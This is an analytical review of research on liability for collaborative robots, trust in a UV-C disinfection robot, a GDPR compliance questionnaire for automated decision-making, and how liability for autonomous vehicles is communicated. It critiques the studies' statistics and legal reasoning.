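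The worker's easiest claim may be against her employer. Under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, an employer is liable when defective equipment injures an employee and the defect is a third party's fault, even if nobody can identify that third party. She would have to show that somebody was at fault, but not whether it was the company that built the arm or the one that wrote the software. The paper does not discuss this Act, though it supports the paper's conclusion better than several of the proposals discussed there.

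### Who holds the log

The worker also has to obtain the log. Leesakul and colleagues cite Wagner, who expects that recorded data will let victims readily identify who was responsible. But the manufacturer or the employer will usually hold the data, and either could be the defendant.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will require logs of interventions and safety software versions to be kept for five years. Data about the software's safety decisions will need to be kept for only one year, and only for machines whose behaviour evolves by itself. Both kinds of record are "exclusively" for showing the authorities that the machine complies. A manufacturer might rely on that word to refuse an injured worker's request for the records, and no court has yet ruled on it. One year is shorter than the usual three-year limit for injury claims, so the most useful data on a cobot built to the EU's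 rules could be gone before a worker sues.

English courts can order a likely defendant to disclose documents before a claim begins, and data protection law lets the worker request her personal data. The revised EU directive helps claimants more. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. The court can also require the evidence in an understandable form, which would be useful if the log were a long file of joint angles and error codes.

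### Data as part of workplace safety

Leesakul and colleagues also link training data to preventing accidents. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff so far as is "reasonably practicable", and puts a similar duty on those who design, make or supply equipment for work. A cobot trained only on data from tall white men might be unsafe around other people, and one that recognises men's voices better than women's might miss a woman's shout to stop. Leesakul and colleagues therefore argue that manufacturers should treat training data as a safety matter, and that employers should check a cobot's suitability before buying it.

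A cobot also has to keep collecting data about the people around it, to avoid hurting them and to provide evidence if it does. This conflicts with the data protection rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. Leesakul and colleagues propose a data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation works out the risks to people before it processes their data. A factory might, for example, keep records of the cobot's speed and force for years but delete video of workers within days unless there has been an accident.

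This is the most useful part of the paper, though it overstates the employer's duty as protecting employees "at all costs". Employers must do only what is reasonably practicable, which depends on weighing the risk against the cost and trouble of reducing it. Breaking these general duties is a crime but does not in itself entitle an injured worker to damages, so the duties are more useful for preventing injuries than for compensating workers.

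### A different answer from the Hub

A year earlier, the Hub had told the government that applying its AI principles through existing legal frameworks would not allocate responsibility fairly and effectively (Krook, Downer and colleagues, 2023, *AI regulation*). The fourteen authors included Ramchurn, but not Hyde. For high-risk systems, they suggested strict liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds, along with ways to trace who was responsible at each stage.

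The two documents are closer than their conclusions suggest. Krook and colleagues were asked about all AI, including software that people adapt and pass on many times, while the cobot paper is about machines already covered by detailed safety law. Both support insurance and better records. Hyde had also co-signed the Hub's 2021 call for a review of product liability, so accepting that current law can govern cobots need not mean opposing reform.

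They differ more over how much to expect of the person harmed. Krook and colleagues considered individual claims a weak remedy, particularly at work, where people may not know that an algorithm is managing them and cannot easily opt out. They wanted continuous monitoring and independent checks. A robot's log is little help to a worker who cannot afford to sue or fears losing her job. The safety duties in the cobot paper address part of this problem, because an inspector can enforce them before anyone is hurt.

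## Studies of trust, automated decisions and how liability is explained

Hyde co-wrote two papers for which researchers questioned people directly, whereas Leesakul and colleagues assessed the law on cobots from statutes and court cases. The two papers examined whether cleaners will accept a robot and whether small businesses can follow data protection law, and both credit the Hub's grant. Hyde also co-wrote a review of research on how companies and authorities explain who is liable for a driverless car.

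### A disinfection robot that stayed off

During the pandemic, people entering a shared room could not easily tell whether it was free of the virus. Swabbing surfaces was costly and gave no immediate result, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Autonomous Cleaning Reassurance*, which describes plans for a small user study with an ultraviolet robot. A related project, Trustworthy Human-Robot Teams, covered both surgery and cleaning. Nik Watson of the University of Nottingham led it, and the Hub's "agile" programme funded it (Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Human-Robot Teams*).

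*They're not going to do all the tasks we do* (Galvez Trigo, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues, 2023), a study from that project, examined whether people trust a disinfection robot more, and feel safer in the room afterwards, if they know more about what it did. The robot, a Helios, uses short-wave ultraviolet light (UV-C), which inactivates viruses but can also burn skin and damage eyes. It therefore has to work in an empty room, so nobody can stand beside it and check the job. Its sensors shut it off if something moves nearby.

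Twenty-three adults took part. Thirteen were professional cleaners or had jobs at least partly related to cleaning, and the other ten were not in cleaning work. They came in pairs, so that they would talk to each other about what they saw. Each person entered a laboratory laid out as a classroom three times and chose a seat as if for a lecture. Before going in, they received more information each time:

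- a sign stating that the robot had disinfected the room
- the same sign, plus a "live feed" of the robot at work
- a heatmap of the room, with colours for the amount of radiation that each area had supposedly received

For safety, the researchers never switched the robot on during the study, but the participants did not know this. The heatmap was a mock-up, designed to get people talking about whether such a display would reassure them.

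After each visit, participants rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table gives the published averages for three questions.

| Question | Sign | Sign and video | Heatmap | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did they feel reassured and safe using the room? | 2.04 | 1.83 | 2.13 | No (p = 0.19) |
| Did they trust the robot to do a good job? | 1.87 | 1.96 | 2.17 | No (p = 0.19) |
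| Did they have enough information to trust it? | 1.72 | 1.98 | 2.30 | Yes (p = 0.022) |

These figures are almost certainly average ranks, not scores out of five. The researchers used a Friedman test, which ranks each person's three answers from 1 to 3, so the averages in each row should add up to 6, and they do. A higher figure means people agreed more on that visit than on the others, but it does not measure how strongly they agreed. The top two rows have the same test statistic, 3.36. This could be a copying error, but it may be genuine because the average ranks in both rows differ from 2 by the same three amounts.

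People felt better informed after the heatmap than after the sign alone. There is no clear evidence that they trusted the robot more or felt safer, although a study of 23 people could easily miss a modest effect. When Galvez Trigo and colleagues asked people to compare each visit with the one before, the number who felt safer rose each time, but the researchers reported no significance test for that question. In their abstract, they nevertheless present an effect of information on trust and reassurance as a finding. The main tests do not support this, although the interviews give it some support, since thirteen people said more specific information reassured them.

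Even the positive result is weakly supported. The comparison between the sign and the heatmap has a p-value of about 0.022, and the researchers mention no correction for comparing three pairs of visits. A common correction would require a value below 0.017. Everyone also had the visits in the same order, because the researchers expected each piece of information to add to the last. Before seeing the heatmap, people had already been in the room twice and discussed the robot with a partner, which might have made them feel better informed anyway.

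After watching the video, ten of the 23 participants moved to seats closer to the robot's route, and another five stayed where they were because they were already close to it. All but six said the heatmap influenced, or would influence, where they sat. Yet only two understood that its colours showed the intensity of radiation. Some worried about what would happen once the "good seats" had gone, and seven realised that they had expected the robot to cover more of the room.

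So people changed their behaviour because of a display that most of them misread and that did not show real disinfection. The typical participant still agreed at the end that the robot would do a good job, though it had disinfected nothing, which clearly shows the difference between being trusted and being trustworthy. A building manager could reassure people in the same way with an attractive screen, even if the robot's lamp was broken. One participant saw the difficulty, saying "I haven't seen the viruses." Several wanted a before-and-after comparison, like those in television adverts for cleaning products. The wider project also aimed to measure how well robots disinfect, which would be better evidence than a heatmap, but the paper contains no such measurements.

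### What the cleaners said about their jobs

Galvez Trigo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the cleaners' expectations of the robot and those of the other participants, either before or after the visits. With thirteen people in one group and ten in the other, though, they could have detected only a large difference. They did not publish separate results for the two groups on trust and reassurance after each visit.

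Only the thirteen people with cleaning-related jobs answered the final questionnaire about working with the robot. Their median answer was 4 out of 5 ("agree") on whether they would be happy to have it on their team, whether it would help them do their job and whether they felt confident about learning to use it. Their median answer was 2 ("disagree") on whether they feared such robots might replace them. Their answers varied most on whether it would reduce their workload and make them safer at work.

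The interviews help to explain why they were relaxed. The robot cannot wipe a table, pick up rubbish or move a chair that blocks its light, so someone still has to clean and tidy the room. The paper's title comes from a cleaner who saw no need for robots to look human, since "they're not going to do all the tasks we do". Another imagined one team member disinfecting while the other did "the actual cleaning". Many called the robot a tool rather than a colleague. Some expected it to save time, but a few thought it might create extra work.

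Some participants were also concerned that robots that could not yet replace anyone might lead to others that could. One said robots were taking jobs from less-skilled people, while another expected new jobs in software engineering and coding. The researchers attribute the worry about less-skilled jobs to the cleaners, but the person they quote is labelled as a member of the public. The labels may be unreliable, because another "member of the public" wanted the robot to recognise "us –all the cleaners".

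This is reasonable evidence that a small group of cleaners liked the idea of this particular robot. It is weaker evidence of what would happen at work. The participants did not have to fit the robot's cycles around a busy hospital ward, and their employers had not recently bought one and announced new rotas. A cleaner's job depends on what the employer does with the time saved, which a laboratory study cannot show. Some participants also said they trusted the robot because they trusted the university running the study, but a contractor's staff might not trust a robot their manager had chosen.

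Hyde is eighth of the ten authors. The paper has no legal analysis and does not specify individual contributions, except that two unnamed authors analysed the questionnaires and two analysed the interviews. The author list is therefore the only evidence that Hyde contributed.

### A questionnaire in place of a lawyer

Small organisations can buy decision-making software without having anyone who knows the law on it. Baguley, Hyde and Fischer (2024), in *Design and Evaluation of a Tool to assist Small-Medium Organisations*, built a prototype to guide them. They used "automated decision-making" to mean decisions about a person that no human takes part in, such as assessing a risk or calculating a price.

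The researchers began by searching Google for free tools, as a small firm might. They compared five in detail, including one from the UK's data protection regulator and one from Microsoft, and then designed their own in three layers. Suppose a letting agency wants software to accept or reject applicants for flats. The bottom layer is a flowchart for lawyers, with questions such as whether Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The middle layer is a second flowchart that puts this question in ordinary words, as whether the agency is processing personal data. The top layer is a Microsoft Form that breaks the question into smaller steps, so the agency's manager can answer without reading the regulation.

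Users cannot skip questions, and each answer determines which one comes next. There are 81 possible routes through the form, leading to 14 endpoints. At the end, the user receives a written summary in four parts:

- actions the GDPR requires, such as carrying out a data protection impact assessment
- suggestions that are good practice but not compulsory
- further reading from official sources
- statements on accountability, including who is authorising the project and how the organisation will monitor and review it

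The tool's legal content follows the EU's version of the GDPR. *Development and evaluation of a framework to support accountability in Automated Decision-Making* (Baguley, 2025) describes the tool as a proof of concept for helping users understand Article 22. That article restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, as refusing them a home probably would. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented.

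The form's simplicity has drawbacks. Microsoft Forms made it hard for users to go back to a question that only a later answer made relevant, so Baguley and colleagues had to repeat some questions. The researchers also assembled each summary by hand from a library of standard paragraphs and emailed it to the user. Two organisations that give the same answers should get the same advice, which makes their records consistent, but a mistake in a standard paragraph would reach everyone whose answers led to it.

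### Four users and a change in the law

Baguley and colleagues recruited five people to evaluate the prototype, and one withdrew. The other four tried it on an automated decision-making product they wanted to introduce in their own business, then completed a usability questionnaire and an interview. All four liked the prototype and said they would use it frequently. Most found it easy to use and not too complex. Participants wanted a less list-like layout and some sign of how long was left, and they criticised the prototype for being unable to deal with nuance.

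The test used real plans, which is a strength, but it measured whether people liked the tool, not whether its advice was right. The researchers do not report asking independent lawyers to review the same four plans or comparing the tool with the free ones they had found. They also do not report whether any of the four organisations later adopted its product or handled personal data better as a result. They suggest that the tool might remove the need for legal advice in simpler cases. To test this, the tool and a solicitor would need to answer the same questions, especially about cases that only appear simple.

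One user thought the tool provided "99% of our answers". Baguley and colleagues quote this as praise, but it could equally be a warning, because a manager who believes it may stop looking for the remaining 1%, which could be the fact that makes the project unlawful. They suggest having a human expert work alongside the tool, though they recognise that the small organisations it is for may not have one. They also say they need more robust evidence that it works.

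Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed the law for British users by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought the section into force on 5 February 2026. The old limits now apply mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other data, the letting agency may be able to rely on its own legitimate interests, without the applicant's consent or proof that automation is necessary for the contract. It must still tell applicants about the decision and let them put their case, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

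A purely British letting agency that followed the prototype's route through Article 22 could therefore wrongly conclude that it needed consent. The original questions remain useful because the EU's version still applies to many British organisations that deal with people in the EU, but the tool would need a separate British route. The regulator (the ICO) has already updated its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, to use the new definition. Keeping the paragraphs up to date may be harder than writing them, particularly because ministers can now change parts of the definition and add safeguards by regulation.

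Hyde's role is better documented here than in the robot study. The tool is part of Baguley's doctoral research, and the University of Nottingham's record of the thesis lists Hyde and Fischer as supervisors. That record does not show who wrote the legal layer, although it is the part closest to Hyde's field. The order of names does not show this either, because the paper lists Hyde second and Nottingham's record of the paper lists Hyde third.

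### Explaining liability to drivers

The tool turns legal duties into questions that a manager can answer. Drivers of automated vehicles need something similar, because they may have to know when they are responsible for the car. Elena Nichele at Nottingham led a Hub project to examine how drivers and third-party insurers understand liability and communicate about it. Horizon Digital Economy Research describes the project in *Communicating Liability in Autonomous Vehicles*. The partners included the University of Southampton, the Policy Institute at King's College London and the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. The description does not mention Hyde.

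In *Trusting Autonomous Transport (Projects Episode)*, Riley interviewed Mohammad Naiseh of Bournemouth University about the project. Naiseh said that people tend to assign more liability to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver in a similar accident. The team wanted to find out how this changes as cars progress from features such as cruise control to full self-driving. It held a couple of workshops with government officials to choose scenarios for its experiments. Shared control emerged as a major difficulty, especially when the car hands over to the driver.

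The wording of instructions to drivers could cause problems. If a manual tells drivers to "be ready to take over", one may keep watching the road while another answers emails and waits for an alarm, and both could believe they were following the instruction. After a crash, there would then be disagreement over what the driver was supposed to be doing, in addition to the causal uncertainty that the Hub had warned the Law Commissions about.

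Naiseh also gave reasons why better wording might not be enough. The facts about a crash may not be available straight away, and a cyberattack could cause one without fault by the driver or manufacturer. Different people also need different explanations, such as what a driver should do when the alarm sounds or where someone hit by the car should send a claim.

### Ninety articles on liability

*Steering through uncertainty* (Akarsu, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reviews 90 academic articles on liability communication, published between 2015 and 2024 and drawn from several disciplines. The researchers use "liability communication" to mean how manufacturers, users, insurers and policymakers tell one another who bears legal, moral or financial responsibility for a harm, and under what conditions. Nichele, Naiseh and Justyna Lisinska of King's College London are among the review's eight authors,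 so it probably grew out of the project.

This account of the review is based on its abstract, which says that explanations of liability often come after something has gone wrong, vary from one source to another and are poorly matched to what the public understands. Akarsu and colleagues arranged the literature under five themes: governance challenges, safety concerns, ownership models, comparisons between countries, and the future deployment of autonomous vehicles. In all five, they traced the failures to ambiguous terms and a lack of standard procedures for explaining liability in advance. They want communication designed around the people who need it, and think it should work even while the law is unsettled.

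The abstract does not give the databases, search terms or inclusion criteria, all of which affect how well the 90 articles represent the field. It also does not give the number of articles that tested members of the public. A survey in which drivers get a rule wrong is much stronger evidence that the rule is confusing than a legal scholar's opinion. A review can collect such surveys, but it does not itself measure what drivers understand.

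The finding about ambiguous terms is still plausible, and lawmakers have acted on a similar concern. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes an offence of marketing a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely. This could stop advertisers from exaggerating what a car can do, but buyers would not learn from it who pays after a crash.

Hyde is the last of the eight authors. Law and the social sciences have no general rule, as some sciences do, that the last author is the senior researcher who supervised the work, and the abstract does not describe anyone's role. The subject is close to Hyde's earlier work on whether consumers can understand their contracts, so Hyde probably contributed on plain language or liability law, but this is an inference.

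A popular article on liability communication, which Insurance Journal (2025) republished from *The Conversation*, contains more practical proposals. Every driverless taxi ride would start with a short, plain-English briefing on who is legally responsible, written with help from consumer groups and accessibility experts. Before passengers book, the app would also tell them who insures the vehicle, the software and the ride.

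The briefing is a good idea, but three insurers' names could leave an injured passenger less sure whom to contact. The passenger first needs one name and a way to make a claim. Where the 2018 Act applies, that name is the vehicle's insurer, and the passenger need not know who ultimately pays. The article also says that most people do not know who pays when a driverless taxi makes a mistake, but gives no survey figures. Researchers could check both the problem and the remedy by asking passengers, with and without the briefing, whom they would contact after a crash.
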